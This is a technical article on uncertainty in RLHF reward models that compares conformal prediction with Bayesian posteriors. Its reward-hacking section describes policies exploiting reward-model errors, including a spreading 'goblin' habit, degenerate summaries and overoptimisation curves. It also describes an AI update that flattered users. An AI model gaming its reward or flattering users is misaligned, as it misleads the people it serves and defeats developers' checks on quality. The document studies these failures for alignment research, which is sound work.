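# Conformal prediction for uncertainty about learned reward functions

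## Learned reward functions and why their errors matter

A reward model is a learned function that scores a response or an action by how good people would judge it to be. Developers of AI systems use reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful answer or a faithful summary, but people can usually recognise one. The developers collect human judgements, fit a reward model to them, and train a second system to score highly on that model. For language models, this procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

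A learned reward function is estimated from a limited number of judgements by particular people, and a system that optimises it will drift towards whatever the function overrates. It therefore helps to know how far to trust each score. The usual proposal is to use Bayesian statistics to produce a probability distribution over possible reward functions. Conformal prediction instead uses a model's errors on held-out examples to produce a set of plausible values that contains the next human judgement at a rate fixed in advance.

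### From judgements to a reward function

The most direct evidence is a rating, a score that a judge gives to a single response, such as 5 out of 7. Fitting a reward model to ratings is ordinary regression, in which training adjusts the function until its output for each response is close to the judge's score. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues describe an earlier project that learned a reward function from human ratings of about 2,500 news summaries. For their own reward model, they collected comparisons, in which a judge read a Reddit post and two summaries of it and recorded which was better. They released almost 65,000 of these records, called preference labels. Comparisons have since become the standard training data for reward models, though the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) also lists demonstrations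 and written critiques.

Getting from preference labels to scores takes an assumption about how judges choose. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a latent reward r(x, y), an unobserved value that governs people's choices, and that the chance of preferring y₁ to y₂ is

P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

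The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, an advantage of 1 gives 73%, and an advantage of 3 gives 95%. Training then fits the reward function to make the recorded labels as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where y_c is the response the judge chose and y_r is the one the judge rejected.

The formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Rewards of 2 and 1 predict the same choices as rewards of 102 and 101, so adding a constant to every score doesn't change the predictions, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. The constant can even differ from prompt to prompt, because both responses in a comparison answer the same prompt. A score of 4.2 therefore has no meaning by itself, and developers set the zero point by convention. Stiennon's team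 shifted their scores so that the human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

A popular way to measure uncertainty is to train several reward models and see how much their scores differ. But two models can agree about every comparison while their scores differ by a constant, so the spread can be large even when the models don't disagree about which responses are better. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models from ETH Zurich, describes this problem and adds a term to the training loss that pulls every model's scores towards zero.

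A reward function can also be learned from unlabelled behaviour. In inverse reinforcement learning, the researcher observes an agent and looks for a reward function under which its behaviour makes sense. For example, a driver who pays a toll to save ten minutes reveals something about how they value time relative to money. This inference also needs an assumption about how people choose, since the driver may be mistaken about the traffic.

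### Optimising against the result

A policy is the system that produces the responses, treated as a probability distribution over them. The simplest way to improve one is best-of-N, which draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward-model score. This changes the output distribution without changing the underlying system. KL divergence measures, in units called nats, how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For best-of-N, the usual formula is log N − (N − 1)/N, which gives about 1.8 nats for N = 16 and about 5.9 for N = 1,000.

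Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Trainers also charge the policy for straying from the reference policy, which is the policy as it stood before this stage of training. The objective is to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β·KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the policy, π_ref the reference policy, and the expectation runs over prompts and the responses that π gives to them. A large β keeps the policy near its starting point. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it preserves some variety in the output, and it keeps the responses close to the kind on which the reward model was trained. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, it was still the most popular restraint of its type in 2026.

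The best policy under this objective has a known form, which Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, take as their starting point:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β).

The arbitrary constant does not affect optimisation, because it multiplies every response's weight by the same factor, though it does matter for measuring uncertainty. But if the reward model overrates one response by δ, the odds of that response against any correctly scored one increase by a factor of e^(δ/β). With β = 0.1, an error of half a point multiplies the odds by about 148.

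### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when a policy gains reward by exploiting the reward model's errors rather than by producing better responses. In one well-documented case, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT's answers rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, and the habit got worse in later models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces it to a reward signal meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality, which accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its uses of "goblin". Engineers compared answers to the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the signal tended to score the answers with those words higher. The designers wanted playfulness, but training also reinforced the creature metaphors that happened to accompany it.

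The habit then spread to answers outside that personality, partly because developers reused model-written text as training data for later rounds. The goblin habit was harmless, but the same mechanism can spread flattery or confident falsehoods just as well. The company noted that the habit had crept in without the failing test or spiking metric that usually reveals a bug.

Stiennon and colleagues had measured the general pattern years before. They optimised summarisers against one reward model, varying the strength of a penalty to control how far the optimisation went, and asked people to judge the results. Light optimisation improved the summaries. Under heavier optimisation, quality fell while the predicted reward kept rising, and eventually the predicted reward was negatively correlated with people's judgements. One heavily optimised summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start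 pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", and summaries of unrelated posts used the same odd phrases.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how optimising against a learned reward affects the reward it is meant to approximate. To avoid the cost of human labels, they used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgements, trained smaller reward models on its preferences, and optimised against those. For best-of-N sampling, the gold reward followed d(a − b·d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and a and b are fitted constants. It rises until d reaches a/(2b) and then falls. If a learned score were the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, picking high scores would partly pick high noise. With equal variances, only half of the apparent gain would be real, but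 the true reward would still rise. Since the gold reward eventually fell, the errors must be more harmful than such noise. In their reinforcement-learning runs, the KL penalty acted like early stopping and gave no extra gold reward at a given KL divergence, though they suspected that this result depended on their settings.

Newer work relates the useful amount of optimisation to the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter model as the judge and trained reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each reward model, they tried best-of-N up to N = 8,192 to find where the gold reward peaked. Their theory predicts that the achievable gain grows like √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence allowed for the policy.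 Once K exceeds roughly log M, allowing more divergence brings no further gain. Ten times as many comparisons therefore raise the useful divergence by only about 2.3 nats, and going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%.

For the smallest reward model, √log M explained 99.2% of the variance in the measured peaks, against 80.3% for √M. Log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment is stronger evidence for steeply diminishing returns than for the exact curve. The experiment also used a model in place of human judges, and it doesn't show how human judges would compare. Score and quality can also diverge outside text. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports training runs in which the reward rose steadily while an oracle's score of the same outputs fell.

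A KL budget limits how far the policy moves, and the limit is the same whether or not the reward model is reliable for the responses the policy moves toward. An uncertainty estimate for each response could make the limit more selective.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Too little data is the most familiar cause. Gao and colleagues found that with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Even with more data, many different functions can fit the labels. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) reports that ten reward models trained on the same data with the same settings gave different scores to the same response. Part of this spread may again come from the free constant, which is harmless, but not all disagreement between models does. Researchers call this uncertainty epistemic, and more well-chosen labels reduce it.

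Judges also disagree with one another, and sometimes with themselves. In the summarisation project, hired labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with each other on 73%. Extra labels will show more precisely how judges split, but they won't make the next judge's answer easier to predict. This part of the uncertainty, called aleatoric, also limits what a test against labels can show. On news summaries, the project's larger reward model matched a labeller's choice 66.5% of the time, almost as often as two labellers matched each other (66.9%).

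The remaining source of error is a model that cannot express what people value. Suppose half the judges always prefer the short answer and half always prefer the long one. The Bradley–Terry model, fitted to the pooled labels, gives both answers the same reward, as if every judge were indifferent. More data does not fix this, because a single score cannot record that there are two groups. The example is simplified, but the problem is common. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) sorted the disagreements in human-labelled datasets by cause and traced most of them to causes such as underspecified tasks and differences over style. Standard reward models treat these disagreements as random noise.

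The labels can also differ from what people would endorse on reflection. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger, and withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) names a new reward signal, built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, as one likely contributor, since such feedback can favour agreeable answers. The update had looked good in offline evaluations and in a trial with a small group of users. An uncertainty estimate calibrated on the same clicks would probably not have revealed the problem either.

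One kind of uncertainty does not always give warning of the others. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) measures disagreement among models and disagreement among annotators separately, then assumes that the error from a badly specified reward is bounded by a function of the two. That assumption may often hold, but it fails when all the models in the collection are wrong in the same way, and Hahami and colleagues cite earlier evidence that collections of reward models do share failures.

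### What the estimate is for

A standard reward model outputs one number and no indication of its reliability. The Bradley–Terry probability does not indicate reliability either, because a predicted preference of 50% may mean that judges are evenly split or that the model has not learned which option they prefer.

Developers can use estimates of a reward model's uncertainty in several ways. During training, they can lower the reward for a response when its score is uncertain, for instance by using the lowest score among several models, so that the policy gains less from errors that make the reward too high. They can also use the estimates to decide when to ask a person. Existing systems already send hard cases to a stronger language model acting as judge, and the same rule could send them to a human. Finally, developers with a limited labeling budget can use the estimates to choose the comparisons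 that would improve the reward model most.

These uses require different information about uncertainty. Choosing what to label next only requires ranking cases by uncertainty. Deciding when to ask a person requires a threshold and some idea of how often the cases below it will go wrong. Caution in training requires the most, because it depends on knowing how large the error could be, on the reward's own scale, for responses that the policy is only beginning to produce.

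Current methods offer little assurance on the last two. *RewardUQ* compared four of them on the same tests and found that none was consistently best. The size and initialization of the underlying language model mattered more than the method. All four also build their intervals by adding and subtracting a multiple of the estimated uncertainty from a score, and someone has to choose the multiple. A Bayesian method would derive the width from a posterior, the distribution over reward functions after updating a prior on the labels, and would also give relative probabilities for the values inside the interval. Conformal prediction would set the width from errors on human judgements kept out of training. It would need no prior, would not require the reward model to be right, and would guarantee an error rate for the interval as a whole. Since a policy will exploit the reward model's errors, is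 uncertainty about a reward better expressed as a probability distribution over rewards or as a set with a guaranteed error rate?

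## How conformal prediction turns past errors into a coverage guarantee

Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered conformal prediction in the 1990s (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026, *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing*). The original method retrains the model for every label the new case might have, which would take far too much computation for a reward model. A variant from 2002, now the most widely used version, trains the model only once. It is called split conformal prediction because it splits the labelled data into one part for training and one for measuring errors.

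### Setting the threshold

Suppose a developer has responses that judges have rated from 1 to 7. Here x denotes a prompt together with a response, and y denotes the judge's rating. The procedure below follows *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021).

1. Train a reward model f on part of the data and keep n rated responses out of training. These n cases are the calibration set.
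2. For each calibration case, compute a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that says how badly the observed label fits the model's prediction. For ratings, the usual choice is the absolute error |y − f(x)|.
3. Choose a target miscoverage α, the share of misses to allow, and let k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up. The threshold q̂ is the k-th smallest of the n scores.
4. For a new case x, the prediction set consists of every label y with s(x, y) ≤ q̂. With absolute errors, it runs from f(x) − q̂ to f(x) + q̂.

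If n = 19 and α = 0.1, then (n + 1)(1 − α) = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest error. If the five largest errors are 1.1, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 2.7, the threshold is 1.6. A new response with a predicted rating of 4.3 gets the interval from 2.7 to 5.9, and since judges give whole numbers, the prediction set is {3, 4, 5}.

The formula uses n + 1 because it counts the new case along with the n calibration cases. With ten calibration errors, a new error has only a 9 in 11 chance (82%) of being no larger than the ninth smallest, even though 90% of the calibration errors meet that threshold. To reach 90% for new cases, the formula picks the tenth smallest, which gives 10 in 11 (91%). With fewer than nine calibration cases, k is larger than n, and the only threshold that guarantees 90% coverage is infinity, so the prediction set contains every possible rating.

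### Why the guarantee holds

If the new response came about in the same way as the 19 calibration cases, and no two of the 20 errors are equal, the new error is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. The interval contains the judge's rating exactly when the new error is no larger than the 18th smallest calibration error. This means that at most 17 calibration errors are smaller than the new error, so it is among the 18 smallest of the 20. The probability that the interval contains the rating is therefore 18/20, or 90%.

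The same argument gives a coverage of k/(n + 1) for any n, as long as k is at most n. Because of the rounding, this is at least 1 − α and exceeds it by less than 1/(n + 1). Ties between errors can only raise the coverage.

The proof's only assumption about the data is that the calibration and test examples are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. This is why every rank is equally likely. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable, and so are random draws without replacement from a fixed pool. A developer can therefore ensure exchangeability by sending a random part of a pool of responses to the judges for calibration. The guarantee then applies to the rest of the pool. It holds for any distribution of errors and requires no assumption about how judges choose, so the Bradley–Terry model doesn't have to be true.

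Exchangeability is easy to lose, though. Training errors can't replace calibration errors, because the model was fitted to the training cases and its errors on them are usually smaller. An exercise in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes a subtler version of the same mistake. A developer compares two models on the calibration set, keeps the one with the smaller errors, and uses those errors to set the threshold. The guarantee no longer holds, because unusually small errors on those particular cases may be part of why the model was kept. New judges or a change in the policy since calibration can also make the new case unlike the old ones.

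The same procedure can be written as a hypothesis test, and much of the current theory takes this form. For each candidate rating y, compute

p(y) = (1 + the number of calibration errors at least as large as |y − f(x)|) / (n + 1),

and keep the candidates for which p(y) is greater than α. In the example, a rating of 3 would mean an error of 1.3. Three calibration errors are at least that large, so p = 4/20 and 3 stays in. A rating of 6 would mean an error of 1.7, which only one calibration error exceeds, so p = 2/20 and 6 drops out. The result is the same set as before.

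Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, use this test to bring the standard method and its many variants into one framework. Suppose the statistician sees all n + 1 examples without knowing which is the new one. Under exchangeability, each example has a probability of 1/(n + 1) of being the new one. Variants for data that are not exchangeable assign other probabilities. If the assigned probabilities are wrong, the miscoverage can exceed α by at most the total variation distance between the assumed and true distributions. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event.

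Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas treat the test as a test of whether the whole dataset is exchangeable. They use classical statistics to show that any procedure that guarantees coverage for every exchangeable distribution must be a conformal procedure with some choice of score. A developer who wants this guarantee without further assumptions can therefore change the score, but can't use a fundamentally different method.

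### When the reward model is bad

The proof does not depend on the quality of the reward model. A poor model might predict a rating of 4 for every response. If at least two of the 19 calibration ratings are a 1 or a 7, the 18th smallest error is 3, and every prediction set runs from 1 to 7. These sets always contain the judge's rating, but the developer learns nothing from them. Angelopoulos and Bates give an even more extreme case, in which the scores are random noise. The prediction set is then a random selection of labels, just large enough to reach the target coverage.

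A poor reward model therefore gets wide intervals, so the width shows how precise the model is. If a developer can't get intervals narrower than ±1.6 on a 7-point scale, the model can't reliably separate a 4 from a 5. Some kinds of error also make the intervals wider than necessary. If a model overrates every response by about two points, symmetric intervals have to extend about two points below the prediction to cover the ratings, and they extend just as far above it, where no ratings lie.

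A developer who worries mainly about overrated responses can use the signed error f(x) − y as the score. The prediction set is then every rating of at least f(x) − q̂, and the judge's rating will be at or above that lower bound 90% of the time.

In every version, the guarantee concerns the label that the next judge gives, even if flattery has influenced it.

### What the 90% averages over

The coverage probability in the proof is an average over the random draws of both the calibration set and the new case. A developer usually has just one calibration set and uses its threshold many times. If that set happens to contain unusually small errors, the intervals for all later cases will be too narrow.

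If the examples are independent draws from one distribution and the scores are continuous, the coverage for a given calibration set follows a Beta(k, n + 1 − k) distribution. Exchangeability alone is not enough for this result. The distribution is Beta because the n calibration errors, expressed as percentiles of all the errors the model would make, behave like n independent, uniformly random points between 0 and 1, and the coverage is the k-th smallest of them.

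The distribution has mean k/(n + 1) and narrows as n grows. For α = 0.1, its standard deviation is about 6.5 percentage points with 19 calibration cases, 3 points with 99, and just under 1 point with 1,000. With 19 cases, the threshold has about an 8% chance of covering fewer than 80% of future ratings. Angelopoulos and Bates consider about 1,000 cases sufficient for most purposes, since coverage then typically lies between 88% and 92%.

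A developer who wants more assurance can set a higher coverage target. Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, shows that lowering the nominal miscoverage by √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)) keeps the coverage at or above the original target with probability at least 1 − δ. With 1,000 cases and δ = 0.05, this means setting a target of 93.9% to be 95% sure of getting at least 90%. Vovk calls this bound somewhat crude, and using the exact Beta distribution lowers the required target to about 91.5%. Split conformal prediction has an advantage over the original method here, because Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for some scores the original method has a probability of nearly α of being given a dataset for which its prediction sets miss almost every future label, even though its average coverage is correct.

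### Coverage for particular prompts

More calibration data bring the overall coverage closer to 90%, but they don't make it equal across prompts. Suppose the intervals contain 95% of the ratings on four fifths of prompts and 70% on the remaining fifth. The average is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, so the guarantee holds, because it only promises this average, called marginal coverage. Conditional coverage would require 90% for each kind of prompt, and in its strictest form for each individual prompt and response. The difference matters for a reward model because if a policy drifts towards the weaker fifth, the intervals there miss 30% of ratings instead of 10%.

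Without further assumptions, a method can achieve exact conditional coverage only with useless prediction sets. Vovk proves this by adapting a lemma of Lei and Wasserman. Suppose a method achieves 1 − α coverage at every input, whatever the distribution of the data. Then at any input whose individual probability is zero, the method must produce an infinitely long interval with probability at least 1 − α. For a finite set of labels, the expected size of the prediction set is at least 1 − α times the number of labels. On a 7-point scale with α = 0.1, that is 6.3 of the 7 ratings. A developer could do as well by randomly returning the whole scale 90% of the time and an empty set otherwise.

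The proof in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* takes any input x and any label y, and alters the distribution slightly so that, with a tiny probability ε, an example is exactly (x, y). Under the altered distribution, x almost always comes with the label y, so the method must include y in its set for x at least 90% of the time. But a sample of n examples will almost never contain the alteration, so the method must include y almost as often under the original distribution. Because ε can be arbitrarily small and y can be any label, every label must be in the set for x at least 90% of the time. The result applies to every distribution in which no single input has positive probability, including smooth and simple ones.

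Text doesn't quite meet that condition, since any particular prompt and response has positive probability. But the argument still works for an input of probability p, although the bound weakens by at most np. For a long response that will probably never occur twice, np is close to zero. A developer also can't avoid the problem by estimating the average rating of each response instead of predicting the next rating. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) lists similar impossibility results for the conditional mean and median.

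A weaker goal is to guarantee coverage for every group of inputs above a certain size. An easy way to get 90% coverage in every group that makes up at least a fifth of cases is to aim for 98% coverage overall. Even if all the misses fall in one such group, 2% of all cases is at most 10% of the group. If errors are normally distributed, aiming for 98% instead of 90% makes every interval about 40% wider. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, prove that no method can do much better if the guarantee must hold for every possible group of that size. This guarantee is hard to achieve because the possible groups include collections of inputs with nothing in common.

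A developer who defines groups of prompts beforehand can get a coverage guarantee for each group. The developer sorts the calibration cases into, say, coding, medical and creative prompts, and computes a separate threshold for each group. The rank argument then applies within each group, so coverage is at least 90% in all of them. For α = 0.1, each group needs at least nine calibration cases of its own, and many more for stable coverage.

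Groups can also be defined by the label, which here is the judges' rating. If only 5% of responses deserve a rating of 1, prediction sets could leave out the correct rating for all of them and still reach 90% coverage overall. A reward model's overestimates would do the most harm on these responses. To prevent these omissions, the developer computes a separate threshold for each rating, using only the calibration responses that judges gave that rating, and uses it to decide whether the rating belongs in a new prediction set. Coverage then holds separately for the responses that judges would give each rating.

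Gibbs, Cherian and Candès generalise the idea from groups to weighted averages. As *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) summarises the condition, for a function h of the input,

E[h(X) · (1{Y ∈ C(X)} − (1 − α))] = 0,

where C(X) is the prediction set and the indicator 1{·} equals 1 when the set contains the label and 0 otherwise. If h is 1 for coding prompts and 0 for the rest, the condition requires exact coverage on coding prompts. If it holds both for a constant and for the length of the response, coverage can't rise or fall steadily with length. Requiring it for every function h would bring back exact conditional coverage and with it the impossibility result, so the developer has to choose a limited family of functions. The protection extends only to the differences that the developer thought to include.

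### Intervals that adapt to the case

If the score is the absolute error, every interval has the same width, which is too wide where judges agree and too narrow where they don't. One fix is to divide the error by an estimate u(x) of the prediction's uncertainty, such as the spread among several reward models. The interval becomes f(x) ± q̂·u(x), where the calibration errors determine q̂. But the spread among models may have little to do with the spread of human ratings, and then the intervals won't reliably be wider where the ratings vary more.

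Conformalised quantile regression, which Romano and colleagues introduced in 2019, estimates the spread of the labels directly. For 90% coverage, the developer trains one model to predict the 5th percentile of the ratings for each response and another to predict the 95th. This only requires a change in the training loss. For the 95th percentile, a prediction that is too low costs 19 times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, so the best prediction is one that 95% of ratings fall below. The score is

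s(x, y) = max(lower(x) − y, y − upper(x)),

which is the distance from the rating to the nearer end of the predicted range, with a negative sign when the rating lies inside. The prediction set extends the range by q̂ at both ends.

Suppose the model predicts a range of 3.5 to 5.0 for a plain factual answer and 1.5 to 6.5 for a joke, and calibration gives q̂ = 0.4. The intervals become 3.1 to 5.4 and 1.1 to 6.9. If the predicted ranges had been too wide, q̂ would have been negative and the intervals would have shrunk. The correction is the same size for both responses, so the difference in width comes entirely from the quantile models. Coverage is still guaranteed only on average. It is close to conditional coverage when the quantile estimates are good, but the developer can't use the calibration step to find where they are bad.

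Tibshirani and colleagues show that, for any distribution of inputs and labels, the score that gives the smallest prediction sets is the inverse of the conditional density. This score is low for labels that are probable given the input and high for improbable ones. Nobody knows the true density, but the result explains why a more accurate model of the ratings gives smaller sets. When some responses have much noisier ratings than others, the optimal score keeps average size down partly by shortening the intervals for the noisy responses, which lowers their coverage. A developer who picks the score with the smallest average interval may therefore get intervals that miss more often on the hardest cases. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend checking coverage separately by group and by prediction set size, since overall coverage doesn't show these differences.

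### From misses to other kinds of loss

Coverage counts all misses equally. If the lower bound on a rating is 5, a rating of 4 and a rating of 1 each count as one miss, though the second is much worse for a developer who trusted the bound. Conformal risk control (Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2024) lets the developer replace the miss with any bounded loss that never increases as the developer becomes more cautious. This definition follows the summary in *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026).

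Let λ measure caution, and let Lᵢ(λ) be the loss on calibration case i, which lies between 0 and B and never increases with λ. The developer chooses the smallest λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

The extra B accounts for the loss on the new case, which is unknown and could be as large as B. If the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, the expected loss on the new case is at most α.

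Ordinary conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, and λ is the threshold. With n = 19 and α = 0.1, the condition becomes (misses + 1)/20 ≤ 0.1, which allows at most one miss among the calibration cases. The smallest threshold that meets this condition is the 18th smallest error, as before.

For the lower bound on ratings, the loss could be the number of points by which the rating falls short of f(x) − λ. A larger λ lowers the bound, so it never increases the shortfall. On a 7-point scale the shortfall is at most 6, and the developer can limit its average to, say, 0.2 points. This takes at least 29 calibration cases, even if none has a shortfall, because 6/(n + 1) must be at most 0.2. Prinster and colleagues give another example, in which a model attaches several labels to each case. Lowering the cut-off for including a label never increases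 the share of true labels that the model misses, so risk control can keep the expected share below a chosen level.

The standard guarantee requires that the loss never rise with λ, and some useful losses don't meet this condition. For example, as a filter on a language model's claims becomes stricter, the share of the remaining claims that are false can go up or down, because the filter may remove true claims as well. The condition can also fail when λ controls which responses a policy produces, since a more cautious policy is not necessarily safer at every step.

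## What a Bayesian posterior over rewards assumes and delivers

Whereas conformal prediction measures the errors of a finished reward model, Bayesian methods deal with uncertainty about the reward function itself. They start from a prior p(r), a probability distribution over reward functions that expresses what the developer believes before seeing any judgements. A likelihood p(data | r) gives the probability of the observed judgements under each candidate function. Bayes' rule combines the two:

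p(r | data) ∝ p(data | r) · p(r).

The developer can use this posterior to compute the probability of any statement about rewards, such as that one response deserves a higher reward than another.

### Inferring rewards from behaviour

In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir (2007) used Bayesian inference to work out what an agent values from what it does. They argued against settling on a single best-fitting reward function, because behaviour usually has several explanations. In their example, an agent keeps returning to a state from which it moves by chance to one of three states. A high reward at any of the three would explain why it keeps returning.

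Their likelihood assumes that an expert in state s is more likely to choose an action a the more reward it leads to:

P(a | s, R) = e^(c·Q*(s, a, R)) / Σ_b e^(c·Q*(s, b, R)).

Q*(s, a, R) is the total discounted future reward the expert can expect after taking action a and acting optimally from then on. The sum runs over all available actions b. The number c measures how reliably the expert picks the best action. If there are two actions and one has a Q* value higher by 1, an expert with c = 1 picks the better action 73% of the time, and an expert with c = 3 picks it 95% of the time. A comparison between two responses is the special case with two actions and no later consequences, and setting c = 1 then gives the Bradley–Terry model.

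Ramachandran and Amir treated the denominator as a constant, while *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the version above, which includes it in full. The denominator depends on R, and without it, raising the reward of every state would make any behaviour look more probable.

Even with the full formula, the expert's choices don't determine c. Doubling every reward and halving c leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a careful expert with weak preferences behaves just like a careless one with strong preferences. The developer has to fix c or rely on the prior to determine it. The likelihood also assumes that the expert is trying to maximise reward and follows the same policy throughout. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that developers can substitute other models of the expert, each of which gives a different likelihood.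 The same demonstrations can therefore lead to different posteriors.

The developer has similar freedom in choosing the prior. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for a developer with no relevant knowledge, and a Laplace prior, which is sharply peaked at zero, when most states probably carry no reward. They also prove that an earlier algorithm by Ng and Russell, which has no explicit prior, returns the most probable reward function under a Laplace prior when the expert's optimal policy is fully known.

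Ramachandran and Amir compute the posterior with a random walk through the space of reward functions. Each step proposes a small change and accepts or rejects it according to the ratio of the posterior densities, so in the long run the walk visits reward functions in proportion to their posterior probability. In simulated worlds of 10 to 1,000 states, the average of the visited functions was closer to the true reward than Ng and Russell's estimate. But the method requires tracking the optimal policy for each reward function visited, which is not practical for a language model.

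### A posterior for a large reward model

For large models, a common shortcut is to freeze the language model and apply Bayesian statistics only to the last layer. The language model turns a prompt and response into a list of numbers z, called an embedding, and the reward is a weighted sum of them, θᵀz. The prior on the weights θ is a normal distribution with mean zero and variance 1/λ for each weight. The Bradley–Terry likelihood gives no exact formula for the posterior, so developers use a Laplace approximation: they find the most probable θ and fit a normal distribution to the curvature of the posterior around it. The covariance of this distribution is H⁻¹, where

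H = λI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) dᵢdᵢᵀ.

In this formula, I is the identity matrix, dᵢ is the difference between the two embeddings in comparison i, and pᵢ is the predicted preference probability. A new response with embedding z gets the reward θᵀz with standard deviation √(zᵀH⁻¹z). The standard deviation is small if past comparisons often varied the features that matter for this response, but only the prior limits it if they never did.

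Suppose judges have made 100 comparisons between a response with a worked example and one without, and they preferred the worked example in 70. Assume that the prior is flat, so λ = 0, and that the two responses in each comparison differ by one unit in a single feature. The most probable margin between their rewards is ln(70/30) = 0.85. H is 100 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 21, so the standard deviation is 1/√21 = 0.22. The 90% credible interval, the range that holds 90% of the posterior probability, runs from 0.49 to 1.21. The logistic function converts this range to a probability between 62% and 77% that a judge prefers the response with the worked example.

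A 90% conformal prediction set for the next label would contain both labels, because the more common label alone would be wrong about 30% of the time. After 10,000 comparisons with 7,000 wins, the credible interval for the win rate would shrink to between 69% and 71%, but the conformal set would still contain both labels. Unlike a set of plausible labels, the posterior separates uncertainty that more data can reduce from disagreement among the judges.

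Developers often simplify further. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in leaving out the factors pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), because recomputing them every time new labels arrive takes a lot of computation. In the example, H would then be 100 instead of 21, and the interval would shrink to between 66% and 73%. Since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, leaving it out at least halves the standard deviation wherever the data outweigh the prior. The study then sets its bounds at half a standard deviation on either side of the reward, a range that would contain only 38% of a normal posterior. The bounds may still be useful for measuring relative uncertainty, but they no longer correspond to a stated probability.

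### Ensembles, dropout and predicted variances

Ensembles of reward models remain the most popular alternative. The models in an ensemble start from different random weights and sometimes train on different data. *RewardUQ* tests one ensemble of 20 small networks that share a frozen language model, and another of eight adapters, which are small trainable additions to the language model's weights. It also tests dropout by switching off random parts of the embedding 20 times and measuring how much the reward varies.

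Gal and Ghahramani interpreted dropout as approximate Bayesian inference in 2016, and people often interpret ensembles the same way. But the spread of an ensemble also depends on how the developer trains it. *RewardUQ* penalises the small networks in its ensemble for moving away from their random starting points, partly to keep them from becoming too alike. A stronger penalty changes the spread without any new evidence about what people want.

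*Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) trains a single model to output a mean and a standard deviation for each reward. It fits both by maximum likelihood, so the method has no prior and no posterior over reward functions. When the researchers reversed some of the training labels, the reported uncertainty rose until about half were reversed and then fell, as it should if it measures conflict among labels. On mathematical, legal and foreign-language data unlike the training data, the uncertainty was 48% to 110% higher than on ordinary chat.

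A preference label carries little information about the standard deviation of a reward margin. A margin of exactly 0.85 and a margin with mean 1.4 and standard deviation 2 both give a 70% preference, so more labels for the same pair would not distinguish them. Distinguishing them requires assuming that rewards vary in a regular way across pairs.

### When the model of the judges is wrong

Suppose the 70% in the example comes from two equally large groups of judges, one of which prefers the worked example 90% of the time and the other 50%. The Bradley–Terry model has one margin for everybody, so after 10,000 comparisons the posterior puts most of its probability between 69% and 71% and practically none on 50% or 90%. The 70% figure is correct for a judge picked at random but wrong for both groups, and more data only narrow the posterior around it. A model with two margins could recover the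 groups if the developer thought to include both margins and knew which labels came from the same judge.

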